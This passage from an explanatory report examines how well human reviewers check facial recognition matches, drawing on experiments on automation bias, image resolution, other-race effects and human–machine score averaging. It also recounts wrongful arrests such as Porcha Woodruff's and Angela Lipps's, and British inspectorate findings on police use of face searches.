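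Even so, reviewers can easily reject more true matches than false ones when nearly all the reported matches are true. If they recognised 95 percent of the true matches, they would still reject about 50 correctly matched people. They would have to recognise more than 99 percent to reject fewer true matches than false ones.

People found the strictest level's false matches hardest to detect, but a strict threshold still leaves far fewer errors after review because it produces far fewer false matches. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. About 900 belong to the loosest level, 90 to the middle one and 9 to the strictest, and one scores higher than any the study tested. At the rates in the table, reviewers would accept about 88 of them. A threshold with a false match rate of one in 100,000 would produce only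 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept two or three.

The differences between algorithms are less certain. At the strictest level, reviewers accepted about 16 percent of one algorithm's false matches and 29 percent of another's, although the two algorithms were similarly accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. That is sensible advice, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the result for those pairs is fairly precise, but another three pairs from the same algorithm might give a different one.

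The reviewers in this study also had to decide for themselves. At work, reviewers usually know that the system has reported a match, which can influence their answer.

### Why a better algorithm can make review harder

Newer algorithms find closer lookalikes than older ones, which may return candidates so unlike the probe that a reviewer can dismiss them at a glance. Clothier and colleagues (2024), in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?*, gave untrained people candidate lists from both kinds of algorithm. According to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, people did worse with lists from the more accurate algorithm. They picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and they were less likely to reject every candidate when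 the person was absent.

This is not a reason for police to go back to older software, because a newer algorithm and a less accurate reviewer can together still find more people. Suppose an older algorithm includes the right person in 80 of 100 lists and a reviewer finds 70 percent of those, or 56 people. If a newer algorithm includes the right person in 98 lists and the reviewer finds only 60 percent of those, they find about 59. When the person being searched for has no record, there is no such gain, and closer lookalikes only make a false identification more likely.

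Argueta and colleagues explain that larger databases also produce closer lookalikes, while the scores of true matches hardly change. White and colleagues suspected the same effect in their passport test. People made as many errors on lists without the applicant as on lists that included an old photograph of the applicant, so ageing could not be the only difficulty. Software that picks eight faces from over a million can find better lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection.

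Longer lists do not seem to help either. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government staff who examined faces for a living reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they chose more wrong people and found fewer of the right ones.

### How few pixels are too few?

Merino and colleagues tested how low resolution in one of the pictures affects matching. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police photographs. Each pair had one sharp picture and one that the researchers had reduced to between 5 and 30 pixels from eye to eye. For comparison, the pictures in the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's algorithm had about 200. Participants had up to 15 seconds for each pair. The researchers also ran the ArcFace network on the same pairs.

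| Pixels between the eyes | People, mated pairs | People, non-mated pairs | People, all pairs | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 26.6% |

The paper describes the human results at 5 pixels as below chance, but "unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, people who often admit they cannot tell will score below 50 percent even if they never do worse than guessing. It is more worrying that people whose answers were hardly better than guesses still felt fairly sure of them. Average certainty fell only from 79.3 percent at 30 pixels to 70.7 percent at 5, on a scale where a firm answer counts as 100 percent, "probably" as 50 and "unsure" as 0.

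The software was far more accurate than the people at resolutions from 30 down to 10 pixels. A reviewer who overruled it on such pictures would usually be wrong. At 5 pixels the software failed too, and reported a match for about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different people. People did slightly better, perhaps because they could still see hair and the outline of the head, but not well enough to make review a safeguard. Real CCTV images may be worse, because these pictures started as good photographs and lost only resolution.

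Expertise does not make up for missing detail. Merino and colleagues summarise a study by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts were right on 94 to 99 percent of the pairs with the best surveillance pictures, but on only 45 to 54 percent of those with the worst. Experts seem to cope better when the picture is good and only part of the face is hidden. Noyes (2025) reports in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people when one face in each pair was masked.

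### Comparing faces of another race

Psychologists have long found that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of others, which is called the other-race effect. A University of Notre Dame study of 4,000 people found that the race of the viewer and the race of the face both strongly influenced accuracy, according to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*. If an algorithm returns more false matches for Black women, as the British police algorithm did, and reviewers are also worse at telling them apart, Black women are affected by both kinds of error.

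Jeckeln and colleagues built a difficult test with 20 pairs of photographs, half of Black people and half of White people, and gave it to 54 Black and 51 White participants. Black participants had a median AUC of 0.67 on Black faces and 0.65 on White faces, while White participants had 0.64 on Black faces and 0.60 on White faces. The researchers had selected the pairs to be equally difficult for both groups, so these small differences do not show that the other-race effect is absent. Untrained people of both races did poorly on these comparisons, on which the two commercial systems again made no errors.

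Not every algorithm did so well. One freely available network had a perfect AUC of 1 on the White faces in this test but only 0.72 on the Black faces, so a reviewer's help would be most valuable when that software compares Black faces.

The mix of people in the gallery can also hide or reverse the effect. In the Australian passport test, participants were right on 52.3 percent of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1 percent of those for Caucasian applicants, the opposite of what White and colleagues expected. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more Caucasian faces to choose from and could probably find closer lookalikes. An organisation therefore has to test its reviewers on candidate lists from its own database to learn whom they are likely to misidentify.

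## Does seeing the machine's answer help or mislead the reviewer?

Unlike most of the people in the tests described so far, an officer who reviews a live alert knows that the system has matched the two faces. The match is good evidence, since the software is usually right, but it can also lead the officer to repeat the software's mistakes.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer over one's own evidence, leads reviewers to accept wrong answers. They can also fail in the opposite way, by overruling right ones. Let a be the share of the machine's answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. Then:

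team accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

The team is more accurate than the machine alone only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × o, where a is the machine's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. If the machine is right 97.6 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the team is more accurate only if the reviewer overrules less than about 1.2 percent of the machine's right answers. This calculation gives both mistakes the same weight. A police force might accept many lost leads to prevent one false arrest, so a less accurate team could still be worth having.

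### How a label changes people's judgement

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels imitated the display that staff watch at passport gates. They were right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and unresolved for the rest. Only 15 pairs showed two different people. Thirty students took part in each of three experiments. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels, and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

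| Instruction | Pairs | Accuracy with right label | With "unresolved" | With wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Mated | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Non-mated | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Mated | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Non-mated | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students did worse with wrong labels than with right ones, even when they were trying to ignore the labels. Those who were checking the labels recognised 69 percent of the non-mated pairs as different when the label gave no answer, but only 48 percent when it wrongly read "same".

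In the third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Over the last 70 pairs, they were less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points for mated pairs and 39 points for non-mated pairs. This is worrying because reviewers using good software also see long runs of correct labels. But each student saw only one non-mated pair with a wrong label in that block, so the 39-point figure depends on 30 answers.

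A label saying "same" or "different" might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much similarity they require before answering "same". In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tried to separate these explanations. They gave 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or from another person. Half the labels said "same" and half "different", regardless of whether the faces matched.

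Volunteers accepted 25 percent of the non-mated pairs when the label said "same" and 17 percent when it said "different". Without labels, the figure was 19 percent. Their sensitivity hardly differed between the two labels. The difference was in the criterion, which measures how far someone leans towards one answer:

criterion = −½ × [z(share of true matches accepted) + z(share of false matches accepted)]

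Here z has the same meaning as in the sensitivity formula. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means the person leans towards answering "different". The criterion was 0.05 for pairs labelled "same" and 0.27 for pairs labelled "different". The volunteers could still tell the faces apart about equally well, but they needed less similarity to accept a pair labelled "same". Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not remove the bias.

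The paper describes the effect as a full step on its seven-point certainty scale, but that applies to the middle of the scale. The average answer moved by only 0.39 of a step. Labels from a person had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer may therefore be no more independent than one who knows the machine's.

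The bias seems to grow when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digitally added mask. The difference in criterion between the two labels was 0.21 without masks and 0.45 with them. People accepted 33 percent of the masked non-mated pairs when the label said "same", compared with 13 percent when it said "different". They were less accurate with masks but just as confident, so their confidence did not reflect how much they were relying on the label.

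In a second study, of 497 people, the researchers told some that the algorithm was right 95 percent of the time and others that it was right 65 percent of the time. The labels were actually right half the time. Even with masks, the difference in criterion was 0.25 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. Knowing that the machine makes errors seems to weaken the bias, though the evidence is clearer for the 65 percent description than for the 95 percent one. Neither description made people more accurate.

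### Why the team does worse than the machine

Labels that are wrong 20 or 50 percent of the time don't represent modern software well. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, based their labels on a real algorithm. It made no errors on their 168 pairs of faces, so in most experiments they introduced errors by reversing its answers on the pairs that scored closest to its threshold. Participants judged half the pairs alone and half with the machine's answer on the screen. In most versions, they knew exactly how accurate the machine was. Each group in the table had between 38 and 53 people.

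| Machine's answers | People alone | People with the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| The same, plus a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Less accurate machine, accuracy known | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Less accurate machine, accuracy unknown | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Poor machine, accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
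| Poor machine, accuracy unknown | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

Every good machine improved people's accuracy, while accuracy hardly changed in comparison groups without a machine. But no group was as accurate as the good machine it worked with. In the first experiment, the machine was right on 82 of the 84 pairs that each person judged with its help, while people got about 70 right. On average, they must have overruled the machine on at least 12 pairs where it was right.

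The inaccurate machine did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even when they did not know how inaccurate it was. They evidently did not follow it blindly and could form some idea of its quality, but they found it much harder to judge whether it was right about a particular pair. The researchers expected people working with the machine to outperform the machine alone when it erred only on pairs that at least 89 percent of people judged correctly by themselves. People working with the machine did no better than it did alone, and they became less accurate on those easy pairs after seeing its wrong answer.

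In the main experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, seeing the machine's answer made people more accurate overall but misled some of them when it was wrong, especially those who trusted it. The 160 participants scored 82.2 percent alone and 91.3 percent with a machine that was right on 95 percent of pairs. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But those who trusted it corrected an average of 1.06 of its 2 errors, while the others corrected 1.33. Without the machine's answer, both groups got about 1.55 of 2 such pairs right.

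The averages imply that a typical participant corrected about one of the machine's two errors and overruled it about two or three times when it was right. But 37 of the 160 participants beat the machine, and 15 of them made no mistakes. The people who equalled or beat it had also been better at comparing faces without its help, getting 85.7 percent right compared with 79.2 percent for the rest. An organisation could look for such people, but it would have to test them, because people's confidence in their ability was not significantly related to how well they did in this study. Some of the 15 perfect scores may also have been luck, since there were only two machine errors to catch.

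All these participants were students or members of the public, and professionals might take more care. But the passport officers White and colleagues tested were no better than students at reviewing candidate lists, so professional experience alone may not protect a reviewer from either mistake.

### When mismatches are rare

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed two different people, whereas hardly any travellers at a border carry someone else's passport. In an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed about 25 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. When most pairs show the same person, leaning towards "same" reduces total errors but lets more impostors through.

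Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether software helps people when mismatches are rare. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix resembled the city's. Only 16 pairs were non-mated. Participants rated each pair first alone and then with the software's help. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers added no errors to the software's answers, which were right for every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in similar tests.

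Both groups improved about equally at telling mated from non-mated pairs. Nobody got a perfect score, although copying the software would have given them one. The group that saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards "same". This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the ratings people gave before seeing the software's answer for a pair.

Seeing the software's score also helped people judge when to be cautious. Those who saw it changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and less when it was close. Those who saw only the verdict changed their ratings by similar amounts in both cases. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend that users always see the score.

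That advice is reasonable, but the paper's title goes too far in suggesting that seeing a verdict biases people. A third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without any software. In ratings made without help, people who saw verdicts did not lean significantly further towards "same" than this third group, and people who saw scores leaned less. The rarity of mismatches could have caused most of the bias, and the scores could have reduced it. Carragher and Hancock found no significant gain in accuracy from adding a score, so a score may help mainly by reducing the tendency to answer "same".

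Because the software was always right, the experiment could not show whether people catch its false matches. Testing that would be harder, because impostors accepted by a passport gate are far rarer than one pair in ten, and they already look enough like the picture they carry for the software to match them. On any police candidate list, by contrast, most of the people are not the person being sought, so a reviewer has no reason to get used to answering "same".

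### When the reviewer is in a hurry

Border officers also work quickly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds for processing each traveller, which involves more than checking the face. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, which disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the machine's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew that the machine was right on 92.3 percent of the pairs.

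People were right on 65.3 percent of the pairs before they saw the machine's answer and on 78.9 percent afterwards. The machine's answer helped most when they had only 2 seconds to view a pair. Final accuracy was 77.6 percent after 2 seconds, 79.3 percent after 5 and 79.8 percent after 10, so the answer nearly removed the effect of time pressure. One reason is that hurried people relied on it more, changing their own answer on 17.7 percent of the pairs they saw for 2 seconds and on 14.8 percent of those they saw for 10.

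The extra reliance is useful only if people can tell when the machine is wrong, and the results suggest that they hardly could. When a participant's first answer differed from the machine's, the participant switched to the machine's answer in about half the cases where it was right and about 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong. (These shares are calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.) Participants who had said they were guessing were much more likely to change their answer than those who had said they were certain, whether or not the machine was right.

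It is unclear whether time pressure makes people accept more machine errors. On the pairs the machine got wrong, seeing its answer reduced accuracy by 44 percent after a 2-second view, 45 percent after 5 seconds and 31 percent after 10. These differences were not statistically significant, and the machine made only two errors at each speed. An earlier experiment with an easier test showed the expected pattern, but its effects were not significant either. The faces were also removed before the final answer, which may have increased reliance on the machine. An officer at a desk can normally look again.

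### When the machine only ranks candidates

Even when a search produces no declared match, the reviewer can see from the order of the candidate list which candidate the machine scored highest. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested how this order affects fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, as part of the examiners' normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print.

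The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, they more often chose someone near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. The researchers had set the order, and a print's position did not make it a closer match, so the order must have influenced the decisions.

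This experiment matters because the participants were specialists doing what looked like ordinary work, unlike the volunteers in the face experiments. They could also check the minutiae. If the order of a list can influence these specialists, it could well influence people who review faces, although that would need a separate test.

### Combining judgements made separately

People and machines do better when they judge separately and someone combines their answers afterwards, as Phillips and colleagues did with facial examiners and an algorithm in 2018. Before averaging two judges' ratings, one puts them on a common scale, for example by dividing each judge's ratings by the size of that judge's random errors. The average is the team's score, and a threshold turns it into "same" or "different".

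Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If M is the machine's sensitivity, P is the person's, and their errors are independent and of equal size after scaling, the sensitivity of the average is:

team sensitivity = (M + P) ÷ √2

In one experiment by Carragher and Hancock, the machine was right on 92.9 percent of pairs, a sensitivity of 2.93, while the people working with it had a sensitivity of 1.70 on their own. Averaging their independent answers would give (2.93 + 1.70) ÷ 1.41 = 3.27, or about 95 percent of pairs right. When people saw the machine's answers before making the final decision, they reached only 2.28, which was better than they did alone but worse than the machine.

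The formula also shows that averaging is better than using the machine alone only if the people's sensitivity (P) is more than about 41 percent of the machine's (M). The machine that was right on 97.6 percent of pairs had a sensitivity of 3.96, and the people who used it had 1.67, or 42 percent of that. Averaging their answers would bring almost no gain, and averaging the same people with a still better machine would be less accurate than using that machine alone.

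In *Unlocking the power of partnership* (October 2025), Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues looked for this limit in answers from experts and untrained people. The closer two partners were in accuracy, the more they gained from combining their answers. The researchers then left out the people who were too inaccurate to help and combined the machine's answers only with those of the rest. This did better than using the machine alone or combining it with everyone.

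These gains come from calculations on answers that people and machines had already given separately. A working system would also need to let the reviewer report obvious errors that averaging might hide, such as a match between a man and a woman.

### When does a reviewer add information?

A reviewer can improve on the machine only if the two make different errors. In the example with sensitivities of 2.93 and 1.70, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would reduce the sensitivity of the average to 2.67, below the machine's own 2.93. Human and machine errors overlap. Carragher and Hancock compared the software's scores with the unaided answers of 383 people and found a correlation of 0.56 for mated pairs, so people tended to fail on the pairs that the software scored as least similar. The correlation for non-mated pairs was weaker, at −0.27. Both figures use answers averaged across many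 people, so one reviewer's errors probably overlap less with the software's.

Whether reviewers make the same mistakes as the software probably depends on the kind of error. Barragan and colleagues argue that software often misses a true match because of something a person can see and allow for, such as an injury or a mask. Its false matches tend to be between people who look alike, and those confuse reviewers too. If they are right, an officer can add more by examining the travellers a gate has rejected than by checking those it has accepted. None of these experiments tested that directly.

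Reviewers must also make their judgement before seeing the machine's answer, and that judgement must affect the final decision. In the experiments on rare mismatches and time pressure, people answered first but could change their answer after seeing the machine's, and they still did worse than the machine. An independent first judgement is useful only if someone keeps it and combines it with the machine's result, or at least investigates when the two disagree.

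Finally, the more accurate judge should have more weight. Ordinary review does the opposite when it gives the final decision to a person who is less accurate than the software. If errors are independent, it is best to weight each judge's scaled rating by that judge's sensitivity. With sensitivities of 3.96 for the machine and 1.67 for people, this would raise the team's sensitivity to 4.30, compared with 3.98 under equal weights. The right weights depend on the pictures and the reviewers, so an organisation can set them only after testing its software and reviewers on pictures like those they compare at work.

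## Why have innocent people been arrested when a person checked the match?

In each of the wrongful arrests described here, at least one person, and sometimes many, checked the computer's result before the arrest. These checks often failed to prevent the arrest because they were not independent. Some reviewers started from the previous person's conclusion, as people also did in the experiments on automation bias. Others relied on the same resemblance that had given the innocent person a high score.

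### From a petrol station video to a cell

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She was eight months pregnant and getting her children ready for school, according to Michigan Public (2025). The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), which ended her lawsuit against the investigating officer, describes how the police came to arrest her.

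On 29 January, the victim spent time with a woman he did not know, shortly before a man robbed him at gunpoint and drove off in his car. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. The investigating officer watched the station's video, thought this woman fitted the description the victim had given, and sent pictures of her for a face search. Eight people then made a decision that led towards the arrest.

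| Person | What they judged | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 73 candidates from the search | Chose Woodruff as the lead |
| Second analyst | The first analyst's lead | Agreed |
| Manager of the unit | The same lead | Confirmed it |
| Victim | Six photographs, one of them of Woodruff | Picked Woodruff |
| Investigating officer | The victim's choice and Woodruff's criminal record | Requested a warrant |
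| Police captain | The warrant request | Approved it |
| Prosecutor | The warrant request | Authorised it |
| Magistrate | The warrant request | Signed the warrant |

Only the first three were responsible for comparing the woman in the video with the stored photographs. The court found no evidence of how the analyst had narrowed 73 candidates to one. An expert for the defence said that the analyst had completed face comparison training sponsored by the FBI, but also did not describe the analyst's method. The last three officials judged whether the written request justified an arrest, so their approval added no evidence that Woodruff was the woman in the video.

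The search used a poor image, a security camera screenshot of a woman whose hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, the woman in the screenshot was also looking to one side. The database held arrest photographs from Michigan, more than five million by an earlier count. Nobody knows whether the woman in the screenshot was among them. If she was not, the list of 73 candidates given to the analyst contained no correct match.

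The police also had information that did not depend on anyone's face. On the day of the search, the victim first said that the woman was called Trinidad. Officers caught a man driving the stolen car that day, and he too identified the woman in the picture as Trinidad and said they were friends on Facebook. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the officer had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. The court accepted that the tattoo might have faded or been out of view. The mismatch alone therefore did not clear Woodruff, but it was a reason to look again before asking for a warrant.

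The officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video clearly was not. But the warrant was valid, and the officer had no power to cancel it. She tried to phone the prosecutor but could not reach anyone. She told the magistrate that the police had the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening on a $100,000 personal bond and went to hospital with contractions. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

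### Why the witness was not a second opinion

The investigating officer asked for the warrant because the victim had picked Woodruff's photograph. The software had searched for the people who looked most like the real woman, and a witness shown one of those people is likely to be misled by the same resemblance. The victim's choice was therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed, even though he had spent hours with the real woman.

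A photo line-up usually contains one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Fillers give an innocent suspect some protection, because a witness who guesses may well pick one of them instead. They give much less protection if only the suspect resembles the culprit. In Woodruff's case an officer chose the five fillers by hand, while the software had drawn its candidates from a database of millions.

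A witness's choice is weaker evidence when the suspect looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a witness picks the culprit 60 percent of the time when the culprit is in a line-up of six, and picks somebody 50 percent of the time when the culprit is absent. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, the wrong picks are spread evenly over six people and the suspect is picked about 8 percent of the time. A guilty suspect is then about seven times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. If the innocent suspect looks much more like the culprit than the fillers do and receives 40 of the 50 percentage points, a guilty suspect is only 1.5 times as likely to be picked. If the police began with even odds that they had the right person, the witness's choice should raise their estimate to 88 percent in the first case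 but only to 60 percent in the second.

Lawyers and psychologists made the same point in two other Detroit cases, those of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver. In both cases, police also requested warrants based on a search result and a line-up built around it, and the witness picked the innocent man. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness for Williams, thought it "highly probable" that Williams looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did. Detroit's police chief conceded in 2023 that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint the line-up.

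A line-up is better evidence when the police found the suspect through something other than appearance. If they had found Woodruff through the stolen phone, there would be no special reason for her to look like the culprit, so a witness who picked her would be adding new evidence. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, therefore advises police to have a substantial basis for suspecting someone before they hold a line-up.

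In Woodruff's case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan did not decide whether a line-up of this kind can justify an arrest. It called the ACLU's arguments compelling and the arrest "troubling for many reasons", but did not rule on the arguments because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt them. The court dismissed the claim because Woodruff had not shown that the officer lied in the warrant request or recklessly left out something important.

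Detroit changed its rules in 2024 when it settled the Williams case. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up, and a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect before officers hold a line-up. *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026) reports that the force ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023. With so few searches, an absence of new wrongful arrests would be weak evidence that the rules work.

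### The same mistakes elsewhere

In 2024, police came to arrest Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. According to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026), a database had flagged him as a "93% match" for the suspect in a child-luring case at a Jacksonville Beach restaurant about 300 miles away. That figure is a comparison score, not a 93 percent chance of guilt. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

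Dillon is now suing. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant request relied on the false match and on a line-up that the match had tainted, as in Detroit. Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reports that his lawyers also say officers did not tell the judge about licence plate records and McDonald's ordering records that pointed away from him. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, the judge who signed the warrant could not have caught the error, because the judge never saw the evidence against the match.

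The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen vehicle that someone had sold in Jacksonville using a fake identity card. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that, according to his attorney, records put him at work hundreds of miles away at the time. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that he spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

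In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes another innocent man whom Jacksonville officers pursued, a 38-year-old she calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove a police report.

McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, concludes that police treated candidates as probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest, rather than only as leads to investigate. That explains only part of the problem, because in both Dillon's and Woodruff's cases police held a line-up after the search. A line-up looks like the investigation the rules call for, which may be why captains, prosecutors and judges accept it.

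Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Face recognition software had linked her to a woman in a bank's surveillance video. A Fargo detective then compared the woman with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and judged from her features, build and hair that they were the same person. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve, after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. The detective's check had repeated the software's comparison, and nobody considered any other kind of evidence until the bank records.

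In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he said he had never visited. The Guardian reported that they held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying it was based on the investigating officer's own visual assessment, made after a face search had returned Choudhury as a match, but an officer who already knows the search result is not judging it independently.

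### How many such arrests are there?

Hoodline reported in June 2026 that the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number that month at "over a dozen". Payne's account of Nick appeared in September, so the figure may already be higher.

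Counts of these arrests differ partly because they were made at different times and partly because people disagree about which cases to include. A cautious count includes only cases in which a court record or the police confirm that a search led to the arrest, while a broader one also accepts the word of the suspect's lawyer. Whoever makes the count must also decide whether to include a person whom police questioned and released, or a person whom a witness picked after the software had suggested several names.

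All these counts are probably too low, because a suspect may never learn that the police used the software. The ACLU's brief cites an October 2024 Washington Post investigation, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants they had used face recognition. The Post's evidence included records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used it, released by departments in 15 states. A defendant who believes that only a witness identified them has no reason to question a face recognition search. A case can also be hidden when the suspect is cleared and their record is erased. The authorities erased Dillon's record, and a judge ordered them to erase Nick's.

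A second Washington Post investigation, in January 2025, found that 15 of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people after the software identified them, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. The practice is therefore not confined to Detroit or Jacksonville. A department is counted among the 15 even if it did this rarely, and many of the people arrested may have been guilty, so the figures do not show that two-thirds of such arrests are unjustified. Departments that keep detailed records may also be more careful than the rest.

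### What the British inspectors found

The British government has answered concerns about biased results by saying that an operator and then an investigating officer make the decisions, not the algorithm. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, reports the test that found the bias. It says that police were "confident" their training and procedures protected the public, and that ministers had asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

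In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the report from the Guardian's coverage. RFR is retrospective facial recognition, a search made after a crime. Intelligence here means information that helps the police decide where to look, and they need to make further enquiries before they act on it. Inspectors also found that some investigators did not make enough of these enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

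These findings undermine the assurance because the second human check depends on the investigator knowing what the first one established. An operator who confirms a match means that the candidate looks enough like the person in the picture to be worth investigating. If the investigator thinks the operator has identified the suspect, neither looks for other evidence, and each can reasonably believe that the other has done so.

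The published extracts refer to "some investigators" but give no rate, so they do not show how common these failures are. The data protection regulator, however, found similar weaknesses when it examined police forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator called compliance "inconsistent overall" and asked forces to improve training and make sure staff understood their roles. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate itself had encouraged forces to make greater use of these searches only a year earlier.

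Inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. These photographs remain in the gallery, so a search can return the people in them as candidates. According to the Guardian, Choudhury believed police had his picture because of an earlier arrest in 2021, which he said was also wrongful.

### When four experts repeat one mistake

The case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, suggests that having more reviewers, or better ones, may not prevent a wrongful arrest. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer returned a list of 20 candidates, including Mayfield.

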